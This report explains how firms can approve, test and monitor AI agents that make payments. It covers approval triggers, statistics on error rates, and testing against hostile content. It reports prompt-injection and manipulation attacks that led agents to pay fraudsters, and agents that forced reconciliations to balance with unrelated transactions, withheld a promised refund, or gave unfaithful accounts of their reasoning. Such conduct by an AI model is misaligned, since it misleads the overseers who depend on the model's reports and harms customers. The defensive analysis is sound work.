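Removing the line about "synthetic employees" affects approvals too, though it seems the least practical of the changes. Managers check a new clerk's payments closely and relax after a year of good work, which is reasonable because a careful clerk rarely becomes careless overnight. But an agent that has made no mistakes for a year can start misreading invoices right after a model update. A firm that no longer thinks of the agent as an employee has less reason to drop an approval trigger just because the agent has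 done well.

The OCC's framework for examiners focuses more on the quality of approval. According to National Law Review, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt what the system does, and just clicking a button to approve may not count as meaningful oversight. Greenberg Traurig adds that large numbers of approvals and monitoring that leaves too little time to step in can both undermine oversight. For example, a reviewer who has to clear 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks.

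Morrison Foerster lists consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume as factors that may determine how closely people are involved. The OCC expects more from a person on the loop than the FSB's draft does. Under the draft, that person may intervene periodically or only where necessary. The OCC describes active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene, so an analyst who reads a report the next morning would meet the draft's definition but not the OCC's.

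When an outside company runs the agent, Mayer Brown recommends that the vendor's contract state what triggers human approval, including the precise threshold at which the agent must stop and ask a person. If a bank sets these triggers only in an internal policy, the vendor's agent may not apply them.

Outside finance, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. It said a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick is a scientific adviser to the British government, writing in a personal capacity.

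In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to distinguish arrangements that are all called "human-in-the-loop". A person may only monitor the system, act once at the end, or exchange questions and answers with it throughout. They argue that these arrangements differ greatly in legal status and safety. A treasurer who can only accept or refuse a finished payment acts once at the end. If the treasurer can also ask for the original invoice, ring the supplier and send back a corrected amount, the review is much closer to an exchange throughout.

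Banks' trade associations want flexibility. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) told the FSB that the board's sound practices and case studies should not become prescriptive rules. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the claim that human oversight makes it possible to regulate AI's decisions, which it also finds in the EU's AI Act. Those who make this claim, it argues, offer neither evidence nor a clear account of what oversight requires. For payments, some evidence comes from cases in which people reviewed the transaction.

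### Three errors at one bank

In August 2020 Citibank was the administrative agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It intended to send them about $7.8 million in interest but sent nearly $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan. Most of that was Citibank's own money.

In a February 2021 ruling, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan described how Citibank mistakenly sent out the principal of a loan to Revlon. Citibank's loan software made it hard to pay interest in the way this transaction required. The easiest method was to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the full loan, then divert the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields. A contractor in India filled in only one. A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in the US approved it, noting that the principal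 was going to the internal account. All three wrongly believed that one field was enough. Before the payment went out, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show the amount. Staff discovered the mistake the next day.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could, because New York law lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a real debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. The loan was not due until 2023, and the court held that the lenders had reason to ask questions before keeping the money.

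The three people each checked whether the entry looked right to them, but none compared the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million they expected to send. A fixed rule could have compared the two amounts regardless of how the loan software worked.

A Citigroup trader in London who entered a $444 billion order in May 2022 got a pop-up warning that listed 711 messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The FCA found that the bank's real-time monitoring was ineffective because staff took too long to escalate alerts about the trade. In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup's London trading company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Approval and monitoring both failed, and the hard blocks the bank had in place prevented most of the damage.

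Citigroup made its largest error by amount in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that an employee using a rarely needed backup screen did not delete the fifteen zeros already in its amount field. A second employee assigned to check the payment missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed the entry some hours later. No money left Citigroup, and the bank said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving. The newspaper also saw an internal report that listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from thirteen the year before.

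These cases make approval look worse than it is, because the payments that reviewers stop every day do not make the news. People also made the original errors in all three, so the cases are weak evidence of how well a person would check an AI agent. The $81 trillion case is still useful because the person who caught the error was looking at different information from the two who missed it.

### How often reviewers catch errors

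Experiments can show how many errors people miss. Few involve payments, but several recent ones test people who check AI output. The main danger in such checks is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's answer without enough thought.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from a chatbot, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average score was 84.9% with the correct advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice, so the training did not stop bad suggestions from misleading the doctors.

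Experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but even experienced reviewers miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

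The design of the review task also affects how well people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many payment screens have the same flaw, because approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written explanation. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it, which is a reason not to choose the agent's strongest supporter as its reviewer.

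Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A well-tested payment agent makes serious errors far less often than once in a hundred payments, so reviewers may miss a larger share of its errors as it improves.

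Comparing two numbers on a screen by eye is a poor way to catch errors. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to different ways of entering data. Students who checked their entries by eye left about thirty times as many errors as those who typed everything twice and let software find the differences. Checking by eye was not significantly better than not checking.

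### What 40 hours of review buys

Reviewing every transfer takes a lot of staff time at scale. If a larger company's agent makes 1,200 transfers a day and each takes two minutes to check, the company needs 40 reviewer-hours a day. That is five people reviewing for eight hours each, or seven people at a more realistic six hours of careful work, plus more to cover holidays.

The benefit depends on assumptions that each firm has to replace with its own figures. In this example, one transfer in 1,000 is wrong, or 300 a year over 250 working days. A reviewer costs $50 an hour and catches 70% of the errors, the rate that Wolfe and his colleagues found for rare items. The software can flag 5% of transfers as unusual, and these include 80% of the errors. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged transfer and catches 90% of the errors among them.

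A second reviewer helps a lot if the two people's mistakes are independent. The first misses 90 errors, and the second catches 70% of those, which leaves 27. But if both trust the same screen, and it shows the wrong amount or account, the second reviewer will usually miss the same errors. The table assumes that the second reviewer catches only 10% of the remaining errors in that case.

| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours a day | Cost a year | Errors stopped | Errors paid |
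|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and monitoring only | 0 | $0 | 0 | 300 |
| One reviewer, flagged transfers | 10 | $125,000 | 216 | 84 |
| One reviewer, every transfer | 40 | $500,000 | 210 | 90 |
| Two reviewers, every transfer, same screen | 80 | $1 million | 219 | 81 |
| Two reviewers, every transfer, independent | 80 | $1 million | 273 | 27 |

A second reviewer costs another $500,000 a year and stops 63 more errors if the two reviewers work independently, but only 9 more if they use the same screen. Citibank's approval of the Revlon payment was the weaker kind of review, since the three people involved shared the same misunderstanding.

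Hospitals have the same difficulty. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse's check for 3,563 doses, but only 36 received an independent one. In nearly all the other cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose already calculated. These checks were not significantly linked to fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses did a second check that the rules did not require, possibly because they chose to check doses they had doubts about.

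The cheapest arrangement depends on the company's average loss per error after recoveries. If that average is below about $580, reviewing flagged transfers costs more than it saves, so limits alone are cheapest. Between about $580 and $15,000, reviewing only flagged transfers is cheapest. Above that, having two independent reviewers for every transfer is cheapest. One reviewer for every transfer, probably the most common arrangement, is never the cheapest in this example.

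That result depends heavily on the software flagging 80% of the errors. If it flagged only half, the reviewer of flagged transfers would stop 135 errors a year, far fewer than someone who looked at every transfer. The two approaches stop the same number when the software flags about 78% of the errors. A company can estimate its own percentage by running the proposed triggers over last year's payments and calculating the share of known errors they flag, although this leaves out errors that nobody discovered.

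Averages also hide rare, very large payments. A company may accept losing $580 on a typical error and still want two people to review any transfer that could cost it $5 million.

### Five triggers

It is sensible for most companies to let routine transfers through within the limits and have a person approve those that meet a trigger. The rules below would suit the manufacturer's invoice agent. Invoices above its $250,000 cap go to a person regardless of these rules.

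| Trigger | Rule | What the approver does |
|---|---|---|
| New recipient | First payment to a supplier, or first after its bank details change | Calls the supplier on a number from the original contract |
| Irreversible payment | Any wire, or an instant payment above $25,000 | Asks whether a slower, recallable method would arrive in time |
| Unusual amount | More than three times the supplier's largest payment in the past year | Reads the original invoice and the order |
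| Conflicting data | Invoice differs from the purchase order by more than 2%, or from the record of goods received | Finds out which record is wrong |
| Cumulative cap reached | Payment would exceed the limit for the supplier or the day | Looks at the payments that used up the cap |

The payment control should apply these rules, since an agent that misreads an invoice may also fail to notice that the amount is unusual. The approver's screen should show the order, the delivery record and the payment history from their original sources, because a summary written by the agent would repeat its mistake. With the delivery record included, the $90,000 invoice for broken goods would reach a person if the warehouse had recorded the damage.

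The rule that a person must approve irreversible transfers should apply only above a threshold. Otherwise, a company that pays all its suppliers by instant payment would send every supplier payment to the reviewer. Transfers between the company's own accounts can skip this rule because the treasurer can send the money back. Transfers between a parent company and its subsidiary are harder to classify. The parent can usually recover the money, but a subsidiary that lends out its last $3 million may miss its payroll, so the need for approval there should depend on the balance left in the paying account.

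Reaching a cap calls for more care than the other triggers, because either a busy week or a fault may have used it up. The approver should release payments above the cap individually without resetting it, since a reset would let the agent send another $5 million with a single approval. The approver also needs enough delegated authority for the payment. A clerk with a $50,000 limit cannot release $600,000 just because the system put it in the clerk's queue.

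The firm has to decide what happens when nobody responds to an approval request. Supplier payments should wait, since a day's delay rarely does much harm. Wages and loan repayments need a named deputy who can answer within the hour. Letting a payment go through after a timeout would defeat the purpose of requiring approval, because a fraudster could send the request late on a Friday, when nobody is likely to respond.

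Managers should also monitor reviewers' decisions. In its draft, the FSB suggests investigating cases in which people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. An approval rate of 99.9% may mean that the triggers flag too many good payments or that reviewers have stopped reading. The company can find out by adding a few false invoices to the queue each month, with no real payment behind them, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Reviewers should know about these tests, and their managers should not judge them by how quickly they clear the queue.

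If 5% of the manufacturer's 125 daily payments are flagged, its reviewer has about six to approve, which takes about an hour. If 200 flagged payments arrive one morning, reviewing them would take 33 hours, so the reviewer should stop the agent and look for the cause before approving any.

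## How can a firm test the system before and after it goes live?

A treasurer needs some idea of how often the system makes mistakes to set sensible limits. Banks already have a routine for deciding how far to trust a model, but they built it for models that produce a number. A system that moves money can get its number right and still make a payment it should not have made.

### Checking an estimate and checking an action

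To validate an estimate, a reviewer compares past forecasts with what happened, looking at the typical error, the largest error, and whether the model tends to underestimate. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes that the April 2026 US guidance keeps the three traditional parts of validation: checking that the method makes sense, comparing its results with outcomes, and monitoring it in use.

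Validating an individual transfer means checking that it was authorised, correct and within every limit in force at the time. A transfer is *authorised* if someone with the power to do so approved this system to make this kind of payment from this account. It is *correct* if the right payee gets the right amount, on time and only once, given the information available.

| Transfer | Estimate or reading | Authorised | Correct | Within limits |
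|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a $20,000 invoice as $200,000 and pays it | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Top-up drawn from a subsidiary whose directors never agreed to it | Right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payment sent again after the bank's reply got lost | Right | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third genuine $240,000 invoice from one supplier in a week, against a $500,000 limit | Right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top-up that followed the approved formula, on a forecast that missed by $3 million | Wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

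A validator who looked only at estimates would notice the first and last rows but pass the other three transfers, although each of those three needs fixing. The last row is not a payment failure, and the treasurer should respond to it by improving the forecast or keeping a larger margin in the account.

Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, proposes validating the whole "delegated decision-and-action system", which includes the model, prompts, tools, permissions and points where people decide. Certavixx is a vendor and its submission is opinion, but the table supports the proposal, because nobody could find the duplicate payment by studying the model.

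### From the inventory to a trial run

The steps of model risk management still work for payments if the firm applies them to the whole system. The manufacturer can use these steps even though it is not covered by bank guidance.

The first is an *inventory entry*. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC envisions an inventory that links each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements. For the invoice agent, the entry should also list the bank accounts it can draw on and the credentials it uses. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for Deloitte, suggest a registry that gives each agent a risk score, which determines what it may do and how closely staff monitor it.

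The firm should use the system's risk tier to decide how much evidence it wants before the system goes live. An autonomous payment agent belongs in the OCC's top tier. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC says the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. An agent that drafts emails to suppliers might need an afternoon of checks by its own department, while the invoice agent needs weeks of testing by people who did not build it.

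*Independent challenge* should start with the assumptions, such as whether "one serious error in 10,000" refers to invoices or dollars. An agent that fails mainly on large, complicated invoices may cause far larger losses than the rate suggests. The challenger should also choose some of the test cases. Management Solutions reports that the April guidance is more flexible about where validators sit in the organisation. That flexibility is reasonable for a minor forecast, but a firm has little reason to use it for a system that can send out $5 million a day.

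The next step is to run the agent on past transactions. The manufacturer has about 32,000 invoices from the last year and knows what it eventually paid on each, so software can compare the agent's decisions with those payments. A person should look into every disagreement, since some will turn out to be clerks' mistakes that nobody noticed. If developers adjust the prompt until the agent does well on these invoices, the results will overstate how well it works, so the reviewer should keep back several thousand that the developers have never seen.

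Past transactions include few of the situations that cause the worst losses, so the firm also needs simulated transactions that involve, for example, a duplicate invoice, a credit note, an unfamiliar currency symbol, or a bank that never replies. If several agents work together, the simulation has to connect all of them. Goss and colleagues describe how one agent might assume that another has finished a step when it hasn't, or how a reconciliation agent and a settlement agent might keep triggering each other.

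The payment control, the short program that enforces the limits, is easier to test because it follows fixed rules. Testers can check that it allows a transfer of $250,000 and refuses one of $250,000.01, and that two requests arriving at the same time cannot together exceed the daily cap.

According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC's framework names adversarial, subjective, red-team and "LLM-as-a-judge" testing. Adversarial and red-team testers try to make a system fail, while subjective testing relies on people's judgement of its output. In LLM-as-a-judge testing, one language model grades another. This is useful for judging whether a letter to a customer is polite, but for a payment, comparison with the purchase order is cheaper and more reliable.

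Finally, the firm can do a *trial run without real money*. The agent reads each day's invoices and writes payment requests, which the payment control records but does not send, while staff pay the invoices as before. Staff should decide each payment before they see the agent's version, or they may copy it. The trial reveals problems that old data cannot, such as a supplier list that updates two hours late. But it does not show what would happen after the agent's payments, such as a supplier applying an overpayment to its next invoice.

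### How many clean runs are enough?

If each payment has the same small chance *p* of a serious error, independent of the others, the chance that none of *n* payments has a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that a clean run cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

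If the system makes no serious errors in a trial of 2,500 payments, about a month's worth for the manufacturer, its true error rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 2,500, or 1 in 833. At 32,000 payments a year, that could mean up to 38 serious errors. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an error. If one error occurs in those runs, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 6,300, and the firm would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

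Even an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, fails this test about a quarter of the time. A firm that sees a single error should therefore not conclude that the agent is bad. It also should not fix the error, rerun the same invoices and call the result clean, because the rerun shows only that the agent can now handle the invoice it got wrong.

Testers can use fewer runs by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose invoices in an unusual currency format make up 0.5% of the total. If the agent handles 300 of them without error, its error rate on them is probably below 1%. If so, they add at most 1 error per 20,000 payments (1% of 0.5%) to the overall rate. Reaching the same assurance with randomly chosen invoices would take about 60,000 runs.

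The arithmetic holds only if the runs are independent. The manufacturer's 32,000 invoices might come from only 200 suppliers, each with its own layout. If the agent's errors depend on the layout, 30,000 clean runs test only 200 layouts, and up to 1.5% of new layouts could still cause errors. Running 300 invoices 100 times each also gives 30,000 runs, but it mostly measures whether the agent is consistent on those 300.

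A model update, even a minor one, can restart the count of clean runs, because those runs came from the previous version. A new version will usually behave much like the old one, but the firm cannot know that in advance. A practical way to check is to replay the archived invoices through the new version. If each test costs five cents, 30,000 tests cost $1,500, and software can run them overnight. Reviewers can then read only the invoices on which the two versions disagree, which might be 40 out of 30,000.

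Live payments are still the best evidence, so the firm should raise its limits in stages as these payments accumulate. The table is based on the assumptions that the count includes the trial run, that no serious errors occur and, pessimistically, that any error would lose the full cap.

| Stage | Cap per payment | Clean payments before it starts | Error rate not ruled out | Loss in a year at that rate |
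|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 2,500 | 1 in 833 | $192,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $800,000 |
| 3 | $250,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $1.6 million |

At 125 payments a working day, the agent would reach the full cap about six months after the trial began. Until then, it should keep drafting the larger payments for people to approve, so that the firm doesn't raise the cap based only on how the agent handles small invoices.

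### How reliable are agents at finance tasks?

Public tests cover accounting better than payments. In *Can LLMs Do Accounting?* (2025), the software company Penrose had several models close a real software business's books each month for a year, which includes matching bank and card balances against the ledger. The best models, Claude 4 and Grok 4, came within 5% of a human accountant's figures in the early months. Their small mistakes then carried forward, and by the end some balances were off by more than 15%, or over half a million dollars. When a balance did not match, models sometimes used unrelated transactions to make up the difference. A payment agent that did this could hide its own overpayment, so it should have no access to the software that reconciles its payments.

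*Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 172 finance and accounting workflows built from companies' real spreadsheets and emails. GPT-5.1 Pro spent about 17 minutes on each workflow and passed 38.4% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25%.

The closest test to treasury work is in *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025). Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai asked a ChatGPT reasoning model to act as a bank's cash manager, choosing which payments to release and how much money to hold back for urgent ones. Without special training, it kept a sensible reserve and put urgent payments first. The results show that the model understood the problem, but the scenarios were small and simulated and it only made recommendations, so they don't show how often it would fail over thousands of payments.

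A good overall result can also hide bad individual actions. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 in a simulated year of running a vending machine, a record at the time. It also told a customer that a $3.50 refund was coming, then decided not to send it. A tester who looked only at the final balance would have missed this, so tests should also check for payments the agent ought to make but does not.

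*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes giving the same result when asked again.

Newer models have replaced all of these and would probably score much higher. But the tests are too small to support a payment limit, whatever the score. A model that passed all 172 of the *Finch* workflows could still fail up to 1.7% of the time by the rule of three, or more than 500 times a year at the manufacturer's volume. The treasurer therefore has to test the firm's own agent on the firm's invoices.

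### Testing against hostile content

The rule of three does not apply to fraud, because fraudsters do not send invoices at random. An agent could process 30,000 honest invoices correctly and still act on the first fraudulent one.

Published failure rates differ widely between models. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents bought from sellers' agents, some of them malicious. Under the strongest manipulation, agents built on GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the malicious sellers, while agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 sent them none. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded.

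Even a low success rate per attempt is dangerous when an attacker can try many times, and a fraudster can easily send a company a hundred invoices. In figures Anthropic published in November 2025, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one test. The chance that at least one attempt worked was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

Standard tests may also make an agent look safer than it is. In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings that included banking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack its testers developed succeeded 81% of the time. The manufacturer should therefore repeat hostile tests with new attacks and outside testers, because resisting old attacks mainly shows that the agent is protected against those attacks.

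The firm should report two results from each exercise: how often the agent was fooled and how often money would have left the company. Suppose testers send 200 hostile invoices, the agent asks to pay the fraudster's account nine times, and the payment control refuses all nine because the account is not on the supplier list. No money would have left, but the agent was fooled 4.5% of the time. Only the supplier list stopped those payments, so anyone who can edit it could defeat the control.

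### Money that agents have sent wrongly

The documented cases mostly involve cryptocurrency, where payments are public and final. Companies have less reason to publish their own.

In November 2024 the operators of an agent called Freysa ran a game with real money. They told the agent never to release the money it held and charged people a fee for each attempt to persuade it otherwise. It refused 481 times, then sent out about $47,000 on the 482nd attempt. A tester who stopped after 400 attempts would have seen no failures.

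Another agent, AIXBT, lost about $106,000 in March 2025 after an intruder got into its operators' control panel and queued instructions to send the money. Testing the model would not have revealed this weakness, because the problem was who could give the agent instructions.

In February 2026, in the case closest to an ordinary payment error, a stranger online asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for a few hundred dollars, and it sent about 52 million of its own digital tokens, nominally worth around $250,000. Its developer, Nik Pash, said the error happened because the agent lost track of what was in its wallet after a restart. The firm should therefore test the invoice agent by restarting it in the middle of a payment run. The payment control should read balances and totals from the bank or ledger, never from the agent's memory.

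Agents can also misdirect incoming payments. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, and for a time Claude told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. A test that covered only outgoing payments would have missed this error.

### Monitoring live payments

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests matching monitoring thresholds to a system's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change, and tracking both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A payment system needs to track both, because one $1.8 million overpayment in 8,000 payments still leaves average accuracy at 99.99%.

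Alerts for break-ins and outages may miss an unauthorised transaction, according to an analysis by Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli, reported in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. The manufacturer could use these checks instead.

| Check | How often | What sets off an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Run 500 stored invoices with known answers | Every night | More changed answers than on a normal night |
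| Compare the agent's log with its list of permitted actions | Every day | Any action outside the list |
| Compare total payments with purchase orders and deliveries | Every day | A gap of more than 2% |
| Examine 50 completed payments chosen at random | Every week | Any wrong payee or amount |
| Count confirmed serious errors | Every quarter | Three or more |

The nightly run can reveal that a vendor has changed its model without notice. Crowell & Moring suggest comparing logs with permissions, which catches an agent that paid a bill correctly but had no authority to pay it. The weekly sample will almost never find a one-in-10,000 error, but it is good at finding common ones. If the agent is slightly overpaying 5% of invoices, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them.

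The threshold of three comes from the accepted error rate. At 1 in 10,000, the agent would make about 0.8 serious errors on average in a quarter of 8,000 payments. Three or more would happen by chance in about one quarter in twenty, and four or more in about one in a hundred. The firm would therefore correct a single error, lower the cap after three while someone investigates, and treat four as strong evidence that the tested error rate no longer holds.

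A firm still needs to revalidate a system that it monitors well. According to Certavixx, presenting monitoring dashboards as validation is a common mistake in the industry. A dashboard might show normal payment volumes for months after the agent has stopped checking for duplicate invoices, because no supplier has sent one.

Certavixx recommends revalidating the system when something changes, because a fixed schedule is too slow for an overnight model update and wasteful for a system that stays the same. Steptoe notes that a change in permissions counts too, so an agent that gains access to wires needs new tests of irreversible payments, while a new model version needs the archive replay. But some changes happen outside the firm without notice, such as suppliers redesigning their invoices or fraudsters finding new tricks. The manufacturer should therefore also repeat the full tests once a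 year, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Records that explain a transfer

If a supplier disputes a payment eight months after it was made, the firm needs to know what happened at the time and which logic and limits applied, since these may have changed. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records that can reconstruct significant AI actions as one of the framework's considerations. Greenberg Traurig gives a more detailed list, which includes sources, tool calls, overrides and system changes. The table shows an invented record of one payment by the invoice agent.

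| Record | Example entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Logic version | Prompt 14, model version of 2 March, code release 31 | Whether the live agent was the approved one |
| Inputs | Copy of the invoice, purchase order, delivery record and supplier's bank details as they stood | Whether the agent misread good data or had bad data |
| Limits in force | $250,000 per payment; $310,000 already sent to this supplier that week | Whether the payment should have gone through |
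| Agent identity | Invoice agent, copy 2, with its own credential | Which system acted, and whose authority it used |
| Action | $84,200 requested at 10:14:07, passed by the payment control, accepted by the bank at 10:14:09 | What money moved, when and where |

The firm should store the agent's output, because rerunning the same invoice may give a different answer and the vendor may have retired the model. It should also store the supplier's bank details as they were at the time, since the current entry may contain a corrected account number. The agent's written reasoning should not be the only record, because models do not reliably report what led to their output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used in only 25% of cases.

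Neither the agent nor its developers should be able to edit these records. Goss and colleagues recommend logs of tool use that nobody can alter. The payment control can write each entry to storage that accepts additions but no changes, with the time taken from an independent clock. Article 4A gives a firm up to a year to object to a debit by its bank, so the firm should keep the records for at least that long. Tax and audit rules will often require longer.

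PYMNTS reports that Polsinelli advises banks to test whether they can suspend an agent, revoke its access and preserve its prompts and logs at the same time. These steps can conflict, because staff who stop the invoice agent by deleting its account may also delete those records. A drill would expose this problem before a real incident.

### Who does the testing

In a bank, *model validators* know how to test a forecast and calculate an error rate, but they may never have seen a payment file, and the April guidance gives them no role with agents. *Operational risk* staff study failures of processes, people and systems, so they are better placed to ask what happens if the bank's reply gets lost or an analyst is away. The *payments control* team knows which accounts and limits are live and can test the payment control. Certavixx warns that when functions such as model risk, operational risk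 and cyber security each see one component, none is accountable for the authority of the whole system.

The bank should therefore name one person to draw on all three teams and sign a single conclusion about the action as a whole. That person fits best in operational risk, since most of the failures in the first table of this section were process failures. A validator should still have to agree to the error rate, because people without statistical training tend to take a month without mistakes as proof that the agent makes none.

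A vendor's own test results can supplement this work, but they are based on other companies' invoices. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, reports that the April guidance streamlined its expectations for validating vendor models. A firm that buys an agent still has to test it with its own suppliers, limits and bank connections.

*Internal audit* checks whether the testing took place and whether the controls worked. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC's framework suggests more frequent or substantive audits for some uses that are consequential, rapidly changing or highly autonomous. An auditor could choose 25 payments at random, ask for the five records behind each one, and try to explain why the money moved without help from the treasury. If the auditor cannot explain an ordinary payment this way, the firm is unlikely to be able to explain a disputed one.
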